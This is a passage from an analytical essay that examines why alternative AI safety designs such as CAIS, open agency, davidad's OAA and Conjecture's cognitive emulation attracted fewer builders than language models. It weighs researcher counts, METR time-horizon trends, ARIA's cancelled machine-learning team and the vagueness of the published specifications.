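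How much luck matters depends on how evenly opinion is split. Suppose half of the arriving researchers prefer language models and the other half prefer the alternative by the same margin. Until one side leads by 41, everyone follows their own taste, so each arrival moves the lead up or down by one at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the mathematics of gambling to work out each side's chances. From a level start, each side wins half the time, and if language models already lead by 20, they win about 74% of the time. If 52% of arrivals prefer language models, the alternative wins from a level start only about 4% of the time. If 60% do, its chance is about one in 17 million.

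The model explains how a lead can keep growing after the reasons for it have weakened. It would support the common claim that language models won by accident only if researchers had been almost evenly divided at the start, and there is little sign that they were.

Unlike the people in Arthur's model, researchers can change their minds. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, the small networks that most sparse coding relies on, and gave that work a lower priority. Crowding can also push researchers away from a popular subject, whereas drivers benefit from using the same side of the road as everyone else. The five-hundredth person to study language models may find less that is new than the fifth person to study a neglected design. In Arthur's model, if each new adopter lowers the benefit for the next, the two technologies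 share the market and neither locks the other out. Some researchers do choose neglected work. Arb Research counted 15 people at AE Studio, a company that looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked.

#### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a related way for an idea to win without being the best. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery*, such an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software people already have. Her main example was neural networks, which researchers knew how to train by the 1980s. The networks did not become dominant until the 2010s, when researchers began running them on graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, but they happened to be very good at the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks need.

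Language models inherited this advantage, and chip companies now design their products around these models. Hooker's argument probably applies best to OAA, because searching for a proof involves a lot of branching, with each step depending on the result of the last, and graphics chips are poor at that. It hardly applies to CAIS or the open agency model, since Drexler expected their parts to be neural networks too. For cognitive emulation, the problem was software rather than chips, since ordinary code runs well on ordinary processors. Conjecture had to write its own programming framework, Tactics, while engineers training a neural network could use mature free tools.

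### Counting the researchers

The yearly reviews estimate how many people work on each research programme, in full-time equivalents. They began in 2023.

| Work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation, later "cognitive software" | About 11 | 1–10 | No public output |
| OAA and other designs with formal guarantees | About 6 | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Interpretability | About 80 | Over 100 | 100–200 on reverse engineering; 50–100 on sparse coding |
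| Training language models to behave well | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 500 |

These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025, and used only public information. According to *Methodology*, which explains how they compiled the 2025 edition, the same person can appear under several headings, and the headings changed from the year before. Those changes probably explain the apparent fall in the last row. That row consists largely of company staff who train commercial models to follow instructions, and many of them would not call themselves safety researchers. The reviewers also admitted that they mostly capture work that already lends itself to papers, which favours language models.

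Even so, the gap is too large for errors of this kind to explain. In 2023, at least seven times as many people worked on interpretability as on cognitive emulation. The changes over time fit less well with the idea that language models drew people away from the alternatives, because every alternative should then have shrunk. Cognitive emulation did, but the group around OAA grew from about 6 people to at least 10, and perhaps to many more. Part of this growth comes from a broader category, which by 2025 included projects unrelated to davidad's post. Part of it is probably real, because ARIA was by then paying people to do this work. If so, some researchers were willing to work on a difficult alternative to language models once there were paid positions.

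The pool of possible recruits was small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* found it plausible that only about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and there were about 600 by 2025. Some of this growth came about because progress in language models convinced many people that advanced AI might arrive soon. Language models may have brought more people into the field than they took from the alternatives. The essay also gives a reason for newcomers to choose language models, describing the alignment of superhuman AI as a machine learning problem, "one we can do real science on as our models get more advanced". A researcher who believed this would have chosen language models regardless of pay or fashion.

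University researchers have more freedom than company staff to pursue an unpopular design, as Drexler did at Oxford. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 44% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2010, 65% in 2019 and 71% in 2022. This left fewer people free to try something like CAIS. But most of the increase came before 2020, when companies were hiring for image recognition, speech and advertising, and language models were not yet industry's main project.

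The open agency model fits this explanation poorly. Drexler designed it around language models, so people who worked on those models were improving its parts and learning the skills needed to build it. If the appeal of language models were the main obstacle, the design that uses them most heavily should have found builders most easily. Yet it never had a dedicated team, while OAA, which requires much less familiar skills, had several.

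### Who left Conjecture, and why

Conjecture is the only organisation known to have lost people as it took up one of these designs. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field, listed interpretability first when summarising the company's work. Over the following months Conjecture turned to cognitive emulation, and many of its interpretability researchers left. They included Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the company's work on sparse autoencoders, which other researchers later developed.

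The skilled researchers who left Conjecture had been studying language models all along, and they continued after the company changed its focus. Their departure from a company with an alternative design therefore supports the explanation less than it first seems to. In 2025 Arb Research still listed Sharkey among the people trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. He had helped to found Apollo Research, another small organisation in London, rather than leaving for a large company with high salaries and enormous computers. In his case pay and computing power look like poor explanations, and attachment to a line of research that was producing results looks like a better one.

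Despite the departures, Conjecture was also able to keep or replace most of its staff. It had at least 22 employees in 2023 and 20 in February 2024. However, some of these employees worked on products, and the total does not show whether new employees could do the same research as those who had left.

The researchers may instead have left because they doubted that cognitive emulation would work, and gone back to language models because they had to work on something. Conjecture had published little that could have reassured them, although its staff presumably knew more than outsiders did.

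Arthur's formula shows how closely the two explanations are connected. Doubt lowers the researcher's own opinion of the alternative, which was 12 in the example. If it falls to 7, below the 8 for language models, the researcher leaves even if language models have no lead. If it falls only to 9 and language models lead by 20, the researcher leaves because of the two combined. Neither would be enough alone, since 9 is still more than 8 and a researcher whose opinion is still 12 leaves only once the lead passes 40. At 9, a lead of more than 10 is enough. Neither doubt nor the appeal of language models can then be singled out as the real reason for leaving.

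In other cases, the right records could answer the question. Exit statements would help most if people wrote them when they left. Now that Conjecture is closing the project, former employees may remember more doubt than they felt. Public statements are also likely to be polite. A private exit interview from early 2023 would be much better evidence, especially if it recorded what would have persuaded the person to stay. Someone who asked for more computing power or a higher salary was probably drawn away, while someone who asked for a clearer plan was probably not convinced.

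Conjecture has not published the hiring records that would show the choices of people who never joined. It was recruiting for both products and research, with the same managers in the same city. If candidates turned down cognitive emulation jobs much more often than product jobs at similar pay, the plan was probably putting them off. If they turned down both and went to companies that train language models, those companies were probably outbidding Conjecture. Refusals caused by doubts about the plan should also have come soon after candidates heard the details, while refusals caused by competition should have come whenever a rival raised its offers.

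## Components overtaken by general models

A team can stop work because it expects general models to do the job first, even if it has all the people it wants and none of them leaves or finds language models more attractive. Suppose the hospital's engineers have enough staff to build the battery forecaster and think it will take eighteen months. If next year's general models will probably forecast battery ageing well enough from the manufacturer's test data, the engineers should cancel the project and wait.

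General models overtake a planned component when they acquire its abilities before its builders finish it. Builders who expect this may abandon a project, even if the models later fall short of those expectations. The explanation therefore depends on what builders believed at the time as well as on what the models could later do.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known reason to expect general models to overtake specialized components comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Two months after Drexler published CAIS, Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, but the amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so researchers instead build what they know about the problem into the program. This helps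 at once and is satisfying, but a few years later computing is far cheaper, and a simpler method based on search or learning makes better use of it.

Sutton's examples cover several decades. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. General methods eventually won in all of these cases, but Sutton did not look for cases where they failed, so his examples show a strong pattern without establishing that general methods always win.

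Cognitive emulation is the design most exposed to Sutton's bitter lesson, since it follows human reasoning steps and Sutton warned against building in "how we think we think". Conjecture knew this and had already accepted that its path would be slower. Sutton recalled the defeated chess researchers protesting that search was not how people played chess. That sounds like an excuse to anyone who only wants a strong chess program, but Conjecture required its systems to reason as people do. If Sutton is right, cognitive emulation would fall behind in ability, but it might still have been safer. Falling behind mattered because Conjecture was also trying to sell its systems to businesses that could buy a general model instead.

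CAIS and OAA conflict with the lesson much less. Drexler expected services to use deep learning, and davidad quoted Sutton's essay to support his own plan. In the 2024 document that set out Safeguarded AI for ARIA, davidad agreed that people could not write the whole world-model by hand. He proposed a language in which experts and AI models could together write many kinds of models, such as differential equations for a generator and a probabilistic model for the weather. This followed Sutton's advice to build in methods for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. But the plan also called for a team to train specialised AI models, and general models later made that team look unnecessary.

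### One model behind many services

In 2023 a critic on LessWrong made a related argument about CAIS. The critic had understood Drexler to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks cheapest to automate. Companies instead trained foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data that engineers can adapt to many tasks at little extra cost. Most of today's language models are foundation models.

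The critic used invented prices to show why this matters. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a model from scratch for any one task. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion on adapting it to each task. For $n$ tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are

$$\text{separate models: } 1000n \qquad \text{one adapted model: } 999 + n$$

A separate model and an adapted general model cost the same for a single task, but for a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the adapted model costs about $1.1 trillion. Nobody would pay for the separate models, and once the general model exists, new services arrive quickly because each is cheap to add. The hospital's demand forecasts, layouts and cost estimates could all come from one model with different instructions.

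This objection is serious against the way many people pictured CAIS, but weaker against what Drexler wrote. The critic conceded that Drexler may not have intended to give the impression of separate models, and called the argument an update to CAIS. Another participant pointed out that Drexler had explicitly allowed services to have broad knowledge, so a general model that checks a layout and stops is still an AI service. The critic also expected some specialisation to survive because large models are expensive to run, so a company that only needs translation has a reason to shrink its model for that task.

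Foundation models weaken one of the safety benefits of having many services. Services adapted from the same model may share its blind spots. Suppose three services check the hospital's layout and each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given fault 0.1% of the time. If they share every blind spot, they all miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third checks add nothing. One participant in the discussion suggested using a model from a different developer as the checker. That helps, but only a few developers train the leading models, so the hospital could not find many independent checkers. The critics within Drexler's open agency model present the same difficulty.

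General models overtook specialized ones, which explains fairly well why no company set out to build a large collection of separately trained services after about 2022. It explains less about the first years after Drexler's report, when general models could not yet do most of the work. Nor does it explain why nobody built the arrangement around the services, with its limits on information and resources, because a general model does not supply one.

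### How long until a general model catches up

Go programs took twenty years longer than chess programs to beat the best people, and no team would cancel a project because a rival might appear in twenty years. The case for waiting depends on how soon general models will catch up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, publishes figures that allow a rough estimate of how long that will take.

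METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates how long a task takes people to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run on its own. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

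*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) reported that public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

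If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, general models reach a task of length $H$ after

$$t = d \, \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

Suppose OAA needs a component that writes a formal model of the hospital's power supply, a job that takes a skilled engineer 100 hours. The time horizon of general models would have to grow from 27 hours to 100, which is about 1.9 doublings, or about 7 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A team that needs eighteen months to build the component would finish nearly a year after general models could do the job.

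This is an extrapolation, and it assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough. The starting figure is also uncertain. METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but its note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026) stressed that the true figure could plausibly be anything from under two hours to more than twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

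Naam (2026) makes a larger correction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Applying these ratios to the 27-hour figure gives only a rough idea of how much shorter the horizon might be on real work, because Naam was not correcting that figure.

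| Assumption | Months until general models can do the 100-hour job |
|---|---|
| 27-hour horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 |
| Horizon really 2.3 times longer | 2.5 |
| Horizon really 2.3 times shorter | 11 |
| Doubling every seven months, as before 2025 | 13 |
| Horizon 33 times shorter in real work | 25 |

Halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling, or 3.6 months, to the estimate. But with Naam's correction, the wait exceeds eighteen months, and the team should build the component after all. He also found that the gap between forecasts and real work was growing, so even 25 months may be too short.

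Splitting a job into smaller parts makes each part easier for a general model to do. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could work on them in parallel. If the 100-hour job consists of ten independent ten-hour jobs, each is already within the 27-hour horizon. CAIS and cognitive emulation both divide work into small, well-defined pieces so that people can check them, and general models learn to do such pieces first.

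A 50% success rate is too low for a hospital, but it may be enough if a checker can reject the failures and the model can try again. Five independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, but in practice attempts are far from independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore raise its success rate only to about two-thirds.

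OAA's components also differ in how easy their results are to check. A proof either passes the checker or does not, so a model can practise on proofs and retry them. There is no such test for finding out what nurses, managers and neighbours want from the power supply, and general models are still weak at some work of this sort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On work that is easy to check, models can go far beyond their average time horizon. ARIA cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. General models should therefore overtake OAA's proof search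 well before they overtake its work with people.

### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI is the best-documented case among these designs of general models overtaking a component, because ARIA had set aside money for a team and then publicly explained why it no longer wanted one.

The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI system act only once software has checked a proof that the system will stay within agreed limits. At the launch in April 2024, ARIA compared the assurance it wanted to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024). The programme had three areas: tools for writing world-models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as electricity grids and clinical trials. ARIA gave the machine-learning team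 four jobs:

1. Train frontier models further so that they could help experts write world-models, for example by extracting physical measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings.
2. Train other copies to search for proofs that a system keeps the risk of harm below a set limit.
3. Develop a training method for controllers that software can verify. When the verifier finds a situation in which a controller breaks the rules, the method adds that situation to the training data.
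4. Set up a process through which the people affected could decide which risks were acceptable and whether to deploy a system.

ARIA's team planned to adapt frontier models rather than compete with them. This made the team's work easy to overtake, because a general model only had to become good enough to do the first two jobs without special training.

ARIA opened the first phase of its search for a machine-learning organisation in April 2025. By June it was offering a single founding team £18 million for the second phase, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It ended the selection in November.

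Davidad, then the programme's director, described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous twelve months, the capabilities of every frontier model had exceeded his expectations, as had METR's measurements. He told two colleagues that ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. He expected many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, and its chief executive agreed.

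Davidad's stated reason for this decision was the falling value of the work, which would have applied however strong the applicants were. ARIA had £18 million to spend on the work, so lack of money cannot explain the decision. A shortage of good applicants might have contributed. In 2024 ARIA had listed as an open question whether it could attract strong enough machine-learning teams to Britain, and outsiders have not seen the applications.

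His expectation of rapid progress has held up so far. The longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours at the start of 2026 and 27 hours by November, on a harder set of tasks. Even people who follow these figures professionally have struggled to keep up. In January, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too low. The November figure was close to her January forecast, so a team that had cancelled a project because of the March figures might have expected even faster progress than it got. It is harder to say whether general models now have the particular abilities that ARIA wanted, since the language in which they were to write world-models was still under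 development.

Davidad later became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run Safeguarded AI since before its launch, replaced him as director. ARIA said that the existing contracts, funding and objectives for the tools would stay the same. Davidad had ended the machine-learning selection himself, so the change of director cannot have been the cause.

In May 2026 Ammann published a new plan for the programme, confirming that ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She attributed the move to the pace of AI progress. Her second reason for changing the programme was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

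Agreement had been central to the most ambitious version of the 2024 plan. In ARIA's plan, the world would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until it had good enough defences against rogue AI. But a government or company that accepts strict safety rules gives up profit and may fall behind rivals that do not. Davidad used a simplified game-theory model to work out when every party would still do best by keeping to an agreement. He thought the parties might accept the restriction if it lasted less than fifteen years and the guarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

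By 2026 ARIA had turned from that goal to "societal resilience", which in practice means making software and infrastructure harder to attack or break. Ammann linked the weaker prospect of agreement to this new goal, not to the £18 million. The two reasons are still connected, because the machine-learning team was supposed to show that a verified controller could outperform an ordinary one, which would have helped persuade governments and companies that they could have safety without giving up much. If they were unlikely to agree anyway, the result would have been worth less even if general models had stopped improving. Davidad did not mention international agreement in the November interview, so the progress of general models was probably the main reason for ending the selection, while the fading hope of agreement did more to shape the new goal.

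ARIA dropped its planned call for physical applications partly because general models were easily available, an obstacle that a better gatekeeper would not have removed. ARIA had wanted to show companies a safer way to deploy AI than ordinary access to a general chat model. That made most sense if developers might keep the most dangerous models away from the public, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this hypothesis false. A hospital that can already use a powerful general model has less reason to wait for one behind a gatekeeper.

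### What general models do not replace

Guarantees are still worth building after general models have removed the reason to build a capability separately. If a model can do a 100-hour job half the time, a hospital using it cannot tell from the success rate whether a particular result is correct. ARIA therefore expanded its verification tools in the same decision that ended the machine-learning work. Both were part of one programme with the same director and budget, so the contrast is good evidence that the machine-learning work ended because general models had overtaken it, not because of a general loss of interest in davidad's ideas.

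The tools gain value as general models improve, because finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks. Suppose the hospital wants to know that its controller always brings the voltage back to normal after a disturbance. Nobody can simulate every possible disturbance, but a mathematician can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity somewhat like energy that keeps falling until the system is at rest, where it is lowest. Such a function may be very hard to find, but checking that it falls is much easier, and a successful check covers every disturbance. General models can do the search, because OAA never required anyone to trust that step.

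ARIA is designing its tools for this division of labour. It wants a database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof and lets many AI agents explore different proofs at once. Davidad also hoped that AI companies would use the tools in training, since a proof has to hold in every case and is harder to fake than passed tests. His leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight security projects, including work on containing AI agents and on the code in Android phones. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed as active a University of Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents, part of its earlier theoretical work.

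With this change, ARIA depends on models that companies train for their own purposes, rather than on a machine-learning team in a secure institution whose board would have had to weigh the public benefit of each release. A sound checker protects against bad proofs, but it does not detect when a specification leaves out the maternity ward. ARIA acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still review. It is also unsure whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

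Cognitive emulation also shows, on a smaller scale, that general models can match a component's capability without necessarily providing the same guarantees. If any general model can read a generator's rating from an old maintenance report, a module trained only for that task is no longer worth building. A record that lets an engineer find a misread figure and rerun the later steps is still useful, and a general model does not automatically provide one. Conjecture's business customers could increasingly get results from general models, which could have contributed to the end of its project. This is a guess, because Conjecture is not known to have given an explanation like ARIA's.

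The main objection to waiting is that it leaves the safety structure unbuilt. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models that write software and prove theorems. They have much less reason to work out how a hospital's doctors and neighbours should agree on an acceptable risk of blackout, so that work is unlikely to happen by default. ARIA gives software as an example of what happens when capabilities advance without matching safety work, since AI agents now write code much faster than anyone can verify it.

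Suppose the safety structure takes two years to build and general models will be able to do the 100-hour job seven months from now. If work on the structure begins now, the hospital will have a capable model without the structure for 17 months. If work begins only when the model arrives, the gap will be 24 months. Over those 24 months, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold at the current rate, or elevenfold at the older rate of doubling every seven months. Neither trend is reliable over that long a period, but even at the slower rate, a structure begun late would have to control much more capable models than the ones its builders started with.

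One advantage of waiting is that builders learn what kind of AI they are building for. In 2024 ARIA described tools for human experts working with AI assistants, but by 2026 it expected AI agents to be the heaviest users. Some early design work will always suit the wrong models. This is a reason to keep the structure flexible, but a weak reason to delay it until the models are finished, since they keep changing.

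Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that leading AI companies will not risk a new approach while larger language models keep getting better. If that progress stalls, the companies will try the proposals already available to them. CAIS, open agency and cognitive emulation might then get another chance, but only if their inventors had described them in enough detail for someone else to build.

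## Designs too vague to build

How much detail a description needs depends on its purpose. It can be a picture of how AI might develop, a list of functions or a specification that someone could build from. For a hospital's power supply, the picture might be that hospitals will gradually replace diesel with batteries. The list of functions would include generating electricity, storing it and switching between sources. A contractor could not start work from either. A specification would call for two 500-kilowatt generators and a battery that can run the operating theatres for five minutes, and give the voltage at which they connect. It would also require the contractor to cut the grid supply and show that the theatre lights stay on.

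A buildable specification is precise enough that an outside team could build the system and tell whether it had succeeded. For an AI system, this takes five items:

- components: the models, programs and people that make up the system
- interfaces: what each component passes to the next, and in what form
- a training method: how the components that learn acquire their abilities
- an acceptance test: a result that outsiders can check and that the system could fail to reach
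- a first task: a job small enough to attempt now

### What the published descriptions supply

The texts to check for CAIS and the open agency model are Drexler's 2019 report and his 2023 post, which sets out open agency in full. For OAA, the main text is davidad's original post. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, written by Kolly and Segerie in April 2023 and proofread by davidad, explains OAA at greater length. The texts for cognitive emulation are Conjecture's 2023 post and the December 2024 roadmap by Leahy and Alfour.

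| Item | CAIS | Open agency model | OAA | Cognitive emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Drexler lists services such as design, criticism and security, but not the systems that provide them | Drexler names proposers, critics and agents, and allows any model in any role | davidad names about ten, from modellers to a bargaining program | No list in 2023; small programs that call language models in Leahy and Alfour's roadmap |
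| Interfaces | Drexler sketches the flow of work for engineering design, without formats | Drexler has goals go in as prompts and plans come out as descriptions, without formats | One formal language for models and specifications, which ARIA later set out to build | None in 2023; an early programming language in Leahy and Alfour's roadmap |
| Training method | Drexler allows several existing methods and chooses none | Drexler mentions training on human feedback as a possibility | Kolly and Segerie describe reinforcement learning inside the world-model, starting from language models' suggestions | None in 2023; Leahy and Alfour describe research on teaching a model selected facts |
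| Acceptance test | Drexler calls for testing before and after release, with no pass mark | None | davidad requires a proof that the policy meets the specification, which nobody has yet written | Conjecture's 2023 test of swapping the system for a human, with no procedure |
| First task | None; Drexler uses engineering design as an illustration | Drexler mentions travel planning in a footnote | None in the post; davidad agreed in the comments to start with much simpler worlds | None in 2023; small applications in Leahy and Alfour's roadmap |

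None of the four designs is specified fully enough to build, but the reasons differ. Drexler left gaps deliberately, davidad's gaps are open research problems, and Conjecture was withholding technical details.

### Functions without implementations

Drexler wrote the CAIS report as a series of documents that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He warned that its topics were often only loosely connected. The main idea came from software engineering, where programmers separate what a component does from how it works so that they can change its internals without disturbing the rest of the program. Drexler suggested treating advanced AI the same way, by starting from the behaviour people want and asking what could produce it. Most writing on AI risk started from a powerful system and asked how it would behave.

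Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. One part of the system talks with the client, and another turns the conversation into technical requirements. The core of the system then proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the requirements and tries again, while a shared library keeps earlier results for reuse. Drexler pointed out that human engineers organise their work in much the same way, and that a single agent would have to do all of these things too. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away", he wrote. This is a good argument that the functions are needed, but an engineer building the system would still have to invent the scoring rule, the simulator and the format of the requirements.

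Drexler came closer to an implementation when he considered how a large collection of services would decide which of them should handle a request. Neural networks often represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and similar things get similar vectors. The collection could give each service a vector $k$ and each request a vector $q$, and send the request to the service with the highest cosine similarity:

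$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}$$

Suppose a request for next winter's electricity demand has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the forecasting service has (0.6, 0.8) and the translation service has (0.6, −0.8). The request's similarity is 0.96 to the forecasting service and 0 to the translation service, so it goes to the forecasting service. Real systems use many more dimensions, and Drexler listed existing networks that already relied on this kind of matching. Anyone building such a system would still have to decide how to train the vectors so that the nearest service is also competent, and how low the best score can be before the system should develop a new service. Drexler did not commit himself to the method, and he thought the picture of services covering a space of tasks would remain useful even if another technique worked better.

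### Research problems inside OAA

OAA has the clearest acceptance test of the four designs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) breaks designs of this kind down into a world-model, a specification and a verifier. But nobody can run the test until the world-model and the specification exist.

Kolly and Segerie showed how much work the world-model alone would take. They compared it to a combination of Google Earth, a city video game and a spaceflight video game, written mostly by language models close to human-level general ability. They called it potentially one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though davidad expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The formal language would have to combine at least seven kinds of mathematical model. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory for reasoning with whole sets of probability distributions, was also new. Kolly and Segerie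 knew of no simulation that had used it, and reported the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the main text on it.

Some parts of the specification are easier to write than others. Davidad's example was that people can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. "The plan treats the neighbours fairly" is harder to specify than "The theatres never lose power for more than three seconds". Kolly and Segerie doubted that a partial list of requirements would remain safe for decades if the system had great influence over the world. Work on the verifier had made the most progress. In 2017 the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons, and by 2022 a million, but for agents trained by reinforcement learning they still worked only in simple environments.

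Nobody could have built OAA from its description in 2023. It still gained the most traction of these designs, which is evidence against the view that a design needs a buildable specification to attract people. Davidad offered researchers separate problems that they could work on before the whole was possible. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* who had limited hope for the whole plan credited him with resting it on "narrow specific testable technical machinery". Kolly and Segerie added a list of possible internship topics, which a mathematician could work on without believing that anyone would ever build the world model that OAA requires.

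Better explanation also seems to have helped. Davidad labelled his post an early draft and said he had aimed to make it worth reading, not as clear as possible. He also wrote that he became less confident in the particular arrangement as he added detail. One of the two people who explained the plan in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* later recalled skimming davidad's post for 15 minutes, not really understanding it and concluding that the plan could not work. Another commenter had talked with davidad for more than 20 hours and found that he had ready answers to a surprising number of technical questions. Much of the detail existed, but only people who could talk to davidad had access to it.

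In May 2023, a month after the long explanation appeared, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* cited it and proposed projects for volunteers and institutions. Most of these projects concerned setting the agenda and modelling the world. The roadmap left training, model checking and simulation for others. The order of events suggests that the explanation made the roadmap easier to write. But davidad was also looking for collaborators, so the roadmap might have appeared without it.

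The central problems are still open. One guiding question in ARIA's newer plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, is how to expand the kinds of system that people can model formally, write safety specifications for and produce proofs about. A funder can pay researchers to work on this question, but a contractor would need the answer before starting to build.

### What readers asked about cognitive emulation

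Readers of Conjecture's 2023 post wanted to know what the company would build. One asked for a concrete research path, expecting alignment problems to show up only there. Three others discussed the proposal for a few hours and published a list of questions. They asked what the building blocks were and which past work had produced powerful systems that people could understand. They also wanted an example of an experiment that would count as part of the project, and more detail on how Conjecture would reduce "Magic", its word for computation that nobody understands.

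The three readers also questioned Conjecture's hope that people who understood a system could predict the limits of its abilities. They replied that a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain would not tell anyone what that person could do at thirty, so understanding a system now might not reveal what it could learn later.

Readers' guesses about cognitive emulation are better evidence of its vagueness than their complaints, because teams working from those guesses would have built unrelated systems. One reader thought the work would consist of explaining parts of existing language models until little Magic was left. Another pictured many fairly small models whose interaction would produce general intelligence. A third expected a simplified copy of the brain's circuits, although Conjecture had ruled out simulating neurons, and estimated that it would take at least hundreds of people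 and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some readers had objections that a fuller description would not have answered. They thought the project was starting too late to finish before dangerous AI arrived, or that its systems could not compete with ordinary language models. One reader had valued Conjecture's earlier research because other people could use it in their own, but thought cognitive emulation would be useful to them only if the whole project succeeded.

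Leahy and Alfour's roadmap appeared 21 months after the post. It has five phases:

1. Tactics, a platform that looks after databases, logins and connections to language models, so that a single line of code can become a working program.
2. CTAC, a programming language partway between ordinary code and prompts. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from a language for writing proofs, in which one command tries a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails.
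3. "Horizontal scaling", which means combining many simple programs into a large system that people can still follow.
4. "Vertical scaling", which means teaching a model harder skills while checking what it has learned at each step.
5. Cognitive emulation itself.

For the third phase, Leahy and Alfour used Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft only by writing short programs called skills. These can call on earlier skills, and because they are programs, a person can read everything the system has learned to do. But the collection soon becomes untidy, starting with sensible entries such as one for crafting a chest and ending with "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour wanted people to be able to review such programs before they run, interrupt them while they run and study the record afterwards. They named several tools that might keep a growing collection in order,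 but left solving the problem until the third phase.

The fourth phase was more speculative. Its most ambitious goal was an "Empty Language Model", which would learn the patterns of language and reasoning but no facts. Engineers would then add facts one at a time and watch how the model generalised from them. Conjecture could not afford to train one, so it studied how existing models change when they learn new facts.

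The roadmap therefore supplies the building blocks that had been requested. A programmer could open Tactics in December 2024 and start writing code, but could not tell whether the result was a cognitive emulation. Leahy and Alfour described the roadmap's last phase through the example of collecting the tricks that mathematicians pass on by word of mouth and turning them into reusable software. They left the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day". Conjecture's product page, *Tactics*, nevertheless called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and invited new partners.

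Conjecture's own staff may have had a clear enough idea of what to build. Leahy and Alfour said that poor software infrastructure had slowed their research more than a lack of ideas had, though they had a reason to emphasise this because they were launching a product to fix it. If they were right, vagueness kept outsiders away from cognitive emulation but did little to slow the people already working on it.

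### Open agency as a specification

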